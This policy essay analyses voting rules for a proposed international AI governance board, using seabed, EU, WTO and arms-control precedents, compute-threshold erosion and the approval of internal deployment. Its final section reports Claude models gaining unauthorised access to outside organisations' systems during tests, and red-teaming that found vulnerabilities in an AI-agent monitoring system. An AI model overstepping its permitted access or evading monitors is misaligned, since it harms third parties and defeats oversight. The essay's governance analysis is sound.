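The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Like an AI body, it had to set rules for a technology that only a few rich countries could develop, before anyone was using it commercially. The original 1982 treaty gave each of the 36 members of its Council one vote. Depending on the subject, decisions required a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus.

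The United States refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Reagan administration objected to compulsory technology transfer, limits on seabed mineral production, and how little influence the United States would have over decisions. The country had no guaranteed seat on the 36-member Council of the International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created. Where a decision needed a three-quarters majority, or 27 votes, a member that opposed it would have needed nine allies to block it. Several other industrial countries, including Britain and West Germany, also did not sign.

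Negotiators rewrote the rules in 1994. Most important decisions now need two-thirds of the votes cast, but a majority in any of four groups can block them. Three of the groups have four members each. One is made up of large consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, one of countries that have invested most in seabed mining, and one of exporters of those minerals. The fourth group is made up of the developing countries among the other 24 members.

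If three of the four large consumers vote against a proposal, it fails even if the other 33 members support it. A two–two split does not block it. A large consumer therefore has no veto of its own, but it needs only two allies to block a proposal instead of nine. The agreement also reserves a seat among the consumers for the country that had the largest economy when the treaty took effect, which was the United States, if that country wants it.

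Britain, Germany, Japan and other industrial countries joined under the revised rules, but the United States did not. The Clinton administration accepted the new voting rules and signed the agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never given the consent the treaty needs. The lack of weighted voting, to which Forethought attributes the American refusal, is therefore an incomplete explanation. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under American law, outside the Authority.

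The groups offer an alternative to national vetoes that would suit the chip-making countries in an AI treaty. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany formed a group with the same rule, any three of them could block a decision. But a group of leading AI powers would be harder to design. If it contained only the United States and China, neither could form a majority alone, so each would probably still ask for a veto.

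The Council needs consensus for some of its most important work, including its regulations for commercial mining. In June 2021 Nauru triggered a treaty provision that gave the Council two years to complete those regulations. The Council missed the deadline and still had not adopted them by the end of 2025. Its voting groups could not break the deadlock because they apply only to decisions that the Council is allowed to make by vote.

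### The European Union

In the Council of the EU, national ministers pass most laws by qualified majority. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed the law, at least 55% of member states (15 out of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can block a law only if there are at least four of them.

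This last condition mattered for the AI Act. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth country to block the law. Negotiators adjusted the text, and all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024. As often happens in the EU, the possibility of a vote encouraged governments to compromise.

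EU foreign policy generally requires unanimity. In May 2022 the Commission proposed an embargo on Russian oil. Hungary held out, and the Council adopted the embargo a month later with an exemption for oil delivered by pipeline. The EU also had to renew its main economic sanctions every six months, and each renewal gave every government a chance to demand something in return for its vote.

In December 2025 the other EU governments extended the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely, so Hungary could no longer threaten to end it. They used an emergency economic provision that requires only a qualified majority. This is unusually good evidence that a voting rule matters, because the members and the subject stayed the same while the rule changed.

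Schulz and König (2000) found that in the 1980s and 1990s, majority voting in the Council shortened the time European Commission proposals took to become law, while involving the European Parliament lengthened it. But the subject can matter more than the voting rule. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU adopted three rounds of sanctions by unanimity in about a week. The AI Act took three years under a qualified majority, partly because it was a long and detailed law that Parliament also had to approve.

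### Comparisons across organisations

The political scientists Blake and Payton collected the founding voting rules of 266 international organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to Forethought. Small organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity. In Blake and Payton's model, a focus on international security raised the probability of a unanimity rule by 48 percentage points.

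The number of founding members also had a large effect. For an organisation with no special focus on security or economics, the model's estimated probability of a unanimity rule is about 50% with five founding members, 25% with 15 and almost zero with more than 40. Unanimity would therefore be a normal choice for a council as small as the one in MIRI's November draft, but unusual for a body open to most countries.

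These figures can't help negotiators choose between thresholds of one-half and three-quarters, because the data group simple majorities with supermajorities. The data also record only one main rule for each organisation, although many use several. They show which rules governments chose but don't measure how well those rules worked.

The most direct comparison of results is a 2022 survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, which Forethought summarises. About 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations rated their own organisation. Delegates whose organisation decided by consensus tended to rate it worse at solving problems. Delegates to regional organisations, and to those whose permanent staff had more independence, gave higher ratings.

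The survey measures opinions, and delegates may blame the voting rule for disagreements that would exist under any rule. Their answers are still useful evidence because delegates see proposals that fail before a vote and never appear in official records. The result for independent staff also suggests that an AI body could become more effective without lowering its quota, for example by letting its inspectors investigate without the board's permission.

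### Did the strict rule cause the deadlock?

Governments are more willing to give up a national veto over postal standards than over their armed forces. Hooghe and Marks (2014) find that states are more willing to give up the veto in organisations with many members, and less willing in those that cover a wide range of subjects. The organisations with the strictest voting rules therefore often handle the hardest subjects, and many of their proposals would fail under any rule.

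Simply comparing organisations that use majority voting with those that require unanimity can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 organisations deal with easy subjects and 50 with hard ones. In both groups, unanimity lowers the share of proposals that pass by ten percentage points. But most organisations with easy subjects use majority voting, and most with hard subjects require unanimity.

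| Subject | Majority voting | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 organisations, 90% of proposals pass | 10 organisations, 80% pass |
| Hard | 10 organisations, 40% pass | 40 organisations, 30% pass |
| All organisations | 80% pass | 40% pass |

Unanimity stops 10% of proposals. The bottom row alone would give an estimate of 40%, because it also includes the effect of the proposals' subjects.

The bias can also make a strict rule look better than it is. Governments that expect a veto may offer only weak proposals, which then pass easily, so an organisation could approve almost everything put to it and still do very little. Some organisations would also not exist in their current form, or at all, without their strict rules. Without the Security Council veto, for example, the United States or the Soviet Union might not have joined the UN.

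In some cases, recorded votes show what another rule would have done, which helps separate the effect of the rule from that of general disagreement. The US Congress delayed the IMF's 2010 reform for years, and a threshold of 80% would have let the other members adopt it without the United States. The case of the WTO's Appellate Body is almost as clear, since 130 members wanted to fill the vacancies. In both cases, the rule let one country block a decision that most others supported.

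Even these cases leave some doubt about the effects of the voting rules, because governments would behave differently under other rules. If the IMF reform had needed only 80% of the votes, the United States might have demanded a larger share of the votes or opposed the reform from the start. If a majority could have appointed WTO judges, the United States might have refused to give the court so much power.

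An AI board would deal with security and economic advantage, where states are least willing to be outvoted. The Security Council is therefore a better guide to how often the board's members would disagree than a technical agency with a simple majority rule. Requiring fewer votes to pass a decision would not remove those disagreements, but it could stop a single government from blocking a decision each time.

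## What happens to safety when a vote fails?

When a proposal fails, the existing rule stays in force, so whether deadlock makes anyone safer depends on what that rule is. If twelve governments can't agree to allow a larger training run, the company doesn't start it. If they can't agree to lower a compute threshold that has become too high, companies go on training under the old one. Only the failure to permit something protects anyone, but high quotas and vetoes make both failures more likely.

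### How a fixed threshold loosens

A compute threshold limits the number of operations, but the danger depends on what the trained model can do. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. If the compute they need falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

effective limit = nominal limit × *g*ᵗ

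The nominal limit is the number in the treaty, while the effective limit is the compute a developer would have needed, using the methods available when the treaty began, to build the best model the treaty now allows. Scher and colleagues assume that methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a nominal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit models that would once have taken 10²⁴ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the effective limit would have risen ninefold without a vote.

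The gain may be much faster than that. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He adds that his answer might change from day to day. The table applies his range and the threefold figure to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain | Effective limit after two years | Time for the limit to loosen tenfold |
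|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 months |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25 months |
| 10× | 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 months |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7 months |

Other estimates differ mainly in the period and the kind of training they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites probably the same study, which looked at 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and estimated a 16- to 60-fold gain a year.

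The formula also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, which is probably wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements help large runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. Some of the measured gain comes from using known methods in larger and larger runs, and a treaty would stop runs from growing. By one calculation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the gains that don't depend on scale came to 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9% a year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably erode faster than 9% a year, because researchers could still invent methods that work well at that size, but it might erode more slowly than the table suggests.

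Results from 2026 give little reason to expect a fixed compute limit to erode slowly. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-3's pretraining. That is well under the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold of MIRI's proposed ban, which a run fifty times larger would have exceeded.

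OpenAI's models have also improved unusually fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss falls with more compute as well as better methods, so this is not an estimate of *g*. LessWrong commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that two years of delayed research and postponed scaling arrived at once, in which case the recent pace may not last.

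Erosion also makes small groups of chips more dangerous. MIRI's November draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues note that smaller clusters will need monitoring as methods improve. After two years of threefold annual gains, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and he rates algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. A board that stayed deadlocked long enough could lose the ability to enforce any limit.

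### Why raising and lowering should need different majorities

The board can later reverse a mistaken cut in the threshold, but it may be unable to undo a mistaken increase. Barnett points out that governments couldn't prove to one another that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. The treaty should therefore require many votes to raise the threshold and few to lower it.

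Suppose the 12 members of a board disagree about the highest safe limit. The most cautious member would accept 1 × 10²³ FLOP, the next 2 × 10²³, and so on up to 12 × 10²³. If every change needs nine votes, the board can't lower a limit of 9 × 10²³, even though eight members think it is too high. It also can't raise a limit of 4 × 10²³, because only eight members want a higher one. The board can't change any limit between those two in either direction.

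Better training methods then raise the effective limit through this range until nine members consider it too high and vote to lower it. A board that started at 4 × 10²³ would end up with an effective limit of 9 × 10²³ without ever approving an increase.

| Votes needed to raise | Votes needed to lower | Limits that no vote can change | Effective limit after erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9, including the most permissive member | 4 to 12 × 10²³ | 12 × 10²³ |
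| 9 | 9 | 4 to 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ |
| 9 | 7 | 4 to 7 × 10²³ | 7 × 10²³ |
| 9 | 4 | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |

Under a three-quarters rule, four members can block a formal increase in the threshold. If four members can also lower the threshold, they can block the same increase when it comes from better algorithms. If lowering it takes more than four votes, better algorithms can erode the threshold and give the permissive members some of what they could not win in a vote.

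The example assumes that members judge a limit by the capabilities it allows, and that the board can vote often enough to keep up. It also shows the weakness of requiring consensus both to raise and to lower the limit, as MIRI's November draft does. Erosion would raise the effective limit to the level preferred by the United States or China, whichever was more permissive. The September draft has no stuck range, because a simple majority can move the threshold either way, but this also makes the threshold easy to raise.

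In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and requiring stronger evidence, rather than a larger majority, to raise the cap than to lower it. An international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, but could raise it only if it considered that safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". That standard is so demanding that it might never be met, whereas evidence of improved efficiency could justify lowering the cap. Aguirre doesn't specify how many countries would have to agree to either change.

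### Emergency powers

Both of MIRI's drafts let the Director-General change the threshold immediately if the matter is urgent and inaction poses a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. Under *Article III* of the September draft, approval takes a majority of the members present and voting.

The November draft requires consensus, and if the council can't reach it, "the proposed changes are not adopted". A single refusal by the United States or China would therefore return a tightened threshold to its old level after thirty days. This might happen even sooner, because each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the article doesn't say whether a member must wait out the thirty days before vetoing an emergency change.

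Neither version of the article specifies whether the Director-General could reissue the same change the following month. Repeated renewals would make a temporary power permanent without the council's consent. If the treaty forbids renewals, the power can only provide a month's delay. That might be enough time to investigate a new training method or persuade a reluctant government, but a company that already planned a large training run could wait until the change expired.

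The wording also lets the Director-General raise the threshold, not only lower it. A Director-General might want to do this if, for example, a country outside the treaty seemed to be pulling ahead. In the thirty days before the council had to vote, a data centre that sustained 10¹⁹ operations a second could complete 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the resulting model would still exist if the council then voted no. It would be safer to let the Director-General act alone only to tighten a limit.

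### Reverse votes

Under a reverse vote, a measure takes effect unless a specified majority stops it. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this rule for challenge inspections, which a member state can request when it suspects another of cheating. Article IX gives the convention's Executive Council 12 hours to stop an inspection by a three-quarters majority of all its members. The council may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion may take part in the decision.

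Stopping an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the council's 41 members. If both of the states involved sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can let the inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it. This is strong protection in principle, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is no evidence of how the council would act under pressure.

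Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the convention but reverse the default, so an inspection goes ahead only if the council approves it. Article III of their draft requires that approval to be by consensus. As the article is worded, either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own data centres. The September draft requires a simple majority, so a suspected country at least could not block an inspection by itself.

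The WTO makes its rulings even harder to stop. Under Article 16.4 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation, unless a party appeals or the dispute body "decides by consensus not to adopt the report". The country that won the case would have to join that consensus, so adoption is practically automatic. Under the earlier GATT rules, adoption needed consensus, so the losing country could block it.

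But the WTO reversed the vote only for some decisions. Appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus, and the United States disabled the appeals court by blocking appointments. A reverse vote on AI limits would be equally fragile if one government could block the budget or leave the Director-General's post empty.

An AI treaty could use a reverse vote to lower the compute threshold. The technical staff would propose a lower threshold, which would take effect unless nine of the twelve members voted against it. Four supportive or absent members would be enough for it to pass. This resembles the rule that lets any four members lower the threshold, except that the staff must first propose the change, so a hostile bloc couldn't act on its own.

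A default that takes effect when a body fails to act is dangerous if it grants permission. MIRI's September draft lets a developer start a monitored run if the agency hasn't responded within thirty days. An understaffed agency would end up permitting runs that nobody had examined.

Silence can also count as consent when governments amend a treaty. *Article XIV* of the September draft normally requires every party to accept an amendment. But if the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This would prevent delays caused by governments that have no objection but never reply. One rejection would still block the amendment. Changing the voting rules requires an amendment, so the parties would find it hard to fix a rule that had caused deadlock.

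### Deadlines and permissions that expire

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his AI coalition, lowered its voting requirement for some decisions when members couldn't agree. Under its interim agreements of 1964, the United States held 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional 12.5% fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement.

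Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%. At first, the United States therefore needed some European support. After 60 days it could proceed with the support of those three countries alone, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because members took most decisions unanimously. They may have compromised because they knew the United States could proceed without the Europeans after 60 days.

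A falling quota, which requires fewer votes after a deadline, suited Intelsat because a late satellite launch was costly and a bad contract was usually survivable. On an AI board, it would suit votes to lower the threshold, and the treaty might require nine votes at first and seven after 60 days. During those 60 days, the effective limit would loosen by about 20% if efficiency improved threefold a year, or by 46% if it improved tenfold. A falling quota for votes to raise the threshold would reward governments for refusing to compromise until the deadline passed.

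Expiry dates also change the default. Suppose the board raises the threshold for one year, and the increase lapses unless nine members vote to renew it. If the vote fails, the stricter limit returns. The board could grant exemptions for individual projects on the same terms. Expiry keeps a permission from staying in force after the evidence for it is out of date, though it can't undo a training run that has already finished.

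Inspections should continue unless a vote ends them. Russia and China vetoed the US proposal to extend the mandate of the UN's experts on Iran sanctions, although the sanctions stayed in force. If an AI treaty gave its inspectors a permanent mandate and set an expiry date on permissions for high-risk AI, a failed vote would leave the inspectors in place and let the permissions lapse.

### Leaving adjustments to technical staff

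The board could avoid some votes by agreeing in advance on a rule for adjusting the threshold. For example, the treaty could divide the threshold by three every year unless nine members voted to keep it. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the effective limit would stay constant during a deadlock. If it improved tenfold, the limit would still loosen, but by a factor of 3.3 a year instead of ten. If it only doubled, the limit would tighten by a third each year.

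Technical staff could measure the gain each year instead of relying on a fixed guess. This would be quicker than a negotiation between governments, but governments would argue about the measurement. The estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, so a government could probably find a respectable study to support whatever threshold it wanted. The treaty should therefore specify the data and method before anyone knows which country the result will favour.

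The draft by Scher and colleagues would also slow the erosion by restricting research that makes AI more capable. The technical body keeps a list of approved training techniques, and runs above 10²² FLOP may use only those. If somebody invents a much more efficient algorithm and the council can't agree on it, developers may not use it in those runs. Deadlock therefore preserves safety here, provided inspectors can recognise the algorithm in a company's code. Smaller runs don't have to follow the list, so it would offer less protection as those runs became able to produce more powerful models.

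A limit could instead apply to a property of the model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a measure that AI companies could share when setting safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how this would work: each company would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. A better algorithm would let a model reach the limit with less compute, but it wouldn't change the limit.

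The proposal relies on companies' own commitments, but a treaty could adopt the same default of stopping development at the limit until someone shows that it is safe to go further. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code, so a company could respect the limit and still make its model much more capable afterwards.

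### When tightening is too easy

A rule that lets a few countries tighten the compute threshold also lets them use it against a rival. Suppose four members have companies that have just finished training models near the threshold. The four members vote to lower it tenfold. Their companies keep the finished models, while everybody else must try to catch up using a tenth of the compute. The cut might improve safety, and the four governments could defend it on those grounds.

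Existing models give some countries a similar head start. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded their proposed training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Their draft would limit further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP but allow people to keep using them. Many have public weights, so other countries could use those too, but not the best private models.

One remedy would be to let a minority lower the threshold only enough to offset erosion. If the technical staff measured a threefold gain over the year, four members could lower the threshold from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would keep the effective limit where it was. A deeper cut would need seven or nine votes. This would let the four preserve the restriction that everyone had accepted without letting them impose a new one on a competitor.

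A small minority could also withhold benefits indefinitely. The case for unequal rules depends on the board being able to correct a wrong refusal later. But if four governments reject every proposal to raise the threshold, whatever the evidence, the refusal may be permanent too. Patients could go without a useful medical system for decades because a few countries distrusted it or wanted something in return for their votes. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing some beneficial AI.

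Suggested conditions under which governments might lift the restrictions include a years-long record of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts about the methods, and strong controls on misuse. Writing these conditions into the treaty would make it harder for a government to keep inventing objections, but disputes would remain because somebody would have to decide whether the conditions had been met. Exemptions for narrow projects might help more, since a government can accept a cancer-screening model without accepting larger training runs in general.

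### Leaving the treaty or building in secret

A government that keeps losing votes may eventually stop accepting the results. Suppose a country gains 10 units a year from membership and loses 4 for each project the board blocks. It stays after two refusals, a loss of 8, and leaves after a third raises the loss to 12, though it may object to the third no more strongly than to the others. Once it leaves, the old threshold no longer binds it, and its rivals have less reason to observe that threshold.

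A blocked country might also remain a member and cheat. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Even an honest government would then struggle to reassure the others. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

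According to Barnett, a state can reverse its refusal to accept verification, but the creation of a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. This favours strict limits even if they drive some countries away for a time, because a country that leaves can come back. The argument fails if the country trains a dangerous model while outside.

Such a treaty might be fragile. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that its proposed agreement between the United States and China would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a little over 6% a year. The estimate isn't specific to deadlock, so it can't be used to work out how much a particular voting rule would add to the risk. Friedman thinks the plan neglects the reasons a government might leave.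 He argues that monitoring can reveal whether a country has broken the rules but doesn't give it a reason to keep accepting them as technology, leaders and relative power change.

A stricter voting rule can therefore reduce safety if it makes collapse much more likely. Suppose it cuts the chance that the board approves a dangerous system from 2% to 1% a year, and half of all collapses lead to somebody building such a system. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if it adds less than two percentage points to the yearly risk of collapse, for example by raising it from 6% to less than 8%.

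Friedman would start with narrower obligations, concessions that governments could reverse, and outside arbitration of disputes. He also recommends withdrawal periods, which would give the other members time to offer a compromise before the limits on a departing country lapsed. Miotti and Wasil's treaty sets the period at six months. That might be long enough to negotiate an exemption, but the departing government could also use the time to prepare its first large training run.

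## How would a vote on internal deployment work?

A vote on internal deployment concerns one system at one company, whereas a compute threshold applies to every developer. MIRI's and MacAskill's designs contain little on how a board would handle a request to deploy a system internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a more detailed procedure, but for a national project in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. An act of Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project's riskiest steps. The members of an international board would be governments instead of experts, so some of the procedure would have to change.

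### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to use 500 copies of it to run experiments and write code for the next model. In the table, "published" marks what Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for the national project, and "inferred" marks what an international body would probably have to add.

| Step | What happens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer wants to use a new model internally, or to give an approved model more access | Published |
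| Application | The company applies through its own government | Inferred |
| Safety case | The developer's technical teams write it and include an emergency plan | Published |
| Checking | Separate teams audit the safety work and estimate the risk | Published; inferred that they answer to the international body |
| Vote | A supermajority of the board must approve | Published |
| Tasks and permissions | The approval covers only the uses it lists | Published |
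| Copies and duration | The approval sets a maximum and an end date | Inferred |
| Updates | A substantially changed model returns to the board | Inferred |
| Emergency stop | Any member of the technical staff can halt work at once | Published for training runs; inferred for systems in use |

The trigger is simple if every new model needs a vote before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review that the company already carries out at this point. A trigger based on capabilities is easier to dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.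 METR had seen extensive private data and still disagreed with Anthropic, so a treaty should not let the company decide whether a vote is due.

Hastings-Woodhouse would make the developers prove that the risk is below a limit set by the board. She compares this with American nuclear regulation, under which reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. She acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. An international board that adopted her standard might refuse most requests to deploy the newest models, however many votes it required for approval.

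Two teams would check the safety case. An audit team would look for gaps in the developers' safety work, while a risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the people who estimate risk from those who manage it, because a manager who wants to proceed may understate the risk. Both teams belong to the national project, but in an international version they should work for the treaty body, since China would be unlikely to accept an American company's estimate of the risk from its own model.

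She also wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, although she admits that fear of a rival could affect how much risk the members accept. Government delegates would find this separation even harder, because they take instructions from officials at home who also worry about who is ahead.

### What an approval would cover

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board approve internal use for some purposes and not others. The company in the example might get permission to use its model for safety research but not for designing a more capable successor. Connecting the model to new data or giving it more computing power would require another vote.

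The number of copies matters because people have to check their work. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, reviewers might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours checking it, and she would put a hard limit on the speed-up. A limit on copies would serve the same purpose. If one reviewer can check the work of 20 copies and the company has ten reviewers, the board should approve 200 copies instead of 500. Since faster chips let each copy do more, it might be better to limit the total compute the company uses to run the model.

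Inspectors could probably check such a limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and running models, among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon. But the power meters and bandwidth monitors it describes can't show what a chip is computing, so inspectors would need the company's logs to find out whether the 200 copies are doing only safety research.

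Companies change their internal models often, and voting on every repair would take up most of the board's time. Staff could approve small changes, but then a company might divide a large change into several small ones. Suppose the treaty requires a new vote when effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more operations, has grown fourfold. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Anthropic used this multiple to decide when to repeat its tests, while OpenAI used two and Google DeepMind six. Four updates that each add 50% would together multiply effective compute by 5.1, though none would require a vote on its own. The treaty should therefore measure growth from the version that the board last approved.

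In the national project, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people, which limits the damage a saboteur could do. The board would make the final decision, and a supermajority would have to approve resuming the run. If an international board of 12 applied the same rule to a system in use and required nine votes to restart it, four members could keep the system switched off indefinitely after a single inspector had raised an alarm.

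### The cost of a six-month delay

AI could improve a great deal while a board was deadlocked. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Over six months the horizon would grow by a factor of:

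2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The best public models have reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 86 hours six months later, or more than two working weeks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month doubling time is accurate to within 10%, the horizon would grow between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold in six months.

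This growth comes from newer models, and the model awaiting a vote doesn't become more capable just because time passes. But its safety case can go out of date if engineers connect it to better tools, or want it to work alongside newer models that nobody has tested it with. The company will probably also have a better model to propose. If it finished a model every three months and each approval took six months, the board would always be voting on a model that the company had already replaced twice.

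A treaty could require the body to refuse any safety case whose tests were more than 60 days old on the day of the vote. The time horizon of the newest models grows by about 47% in 60 days, so even tests that met this limit could be out of date. The rule would also let a hostile government defeat a request by delaying the vote until the tests expired, unless the treaty fixed the date of the vote.

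Delay also gives developers a reason to bypass the board. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's work, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If AI accounted for all of a doubling, a company that lost this help for six months would make half as much progress in that time. The real loss would be smaller, because the company could keep using older models that the board had approved, but it might still be enough to lose a lead.

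A company could most easily evade the board by describing ordinary work as testing. It might also move the work to a country outside the treaty, or its government might order the use of the model on national security grounds. Provisional approvals could reduce the pressure to evade the board. The staff would let the company run perhaps 20 copies on isolated computers while the board deliberated, which would give the company some benefit and the board fresh evidence. These approvals would need a short time limit, or companies would have little reason to seek full ones.

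### What board members could learn

A company may not know what its own models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. If a board had given the model a six-month approval in January, the approval would have expired before anyone knew about the incident.

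These cases also show why a treaty must define internal deployment carefully. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover companies' internal tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and regulators might argue that a test meets that description once the model breaks into a stranger's computer. A treaty could avoid the dispute by requiring approval for any test that gives a powerful model network access, whatever the company calls it.

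Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in AI companies' internal monitoring and risk reporting. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of testing uncovered new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its AI agents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They considered the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A safety case that depends on limited capabilities gives a board little reason to approve the next, more capable model.

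Outside evaluators' access to AI companies improved in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside OpenAI. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and their work covers internal deployment, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

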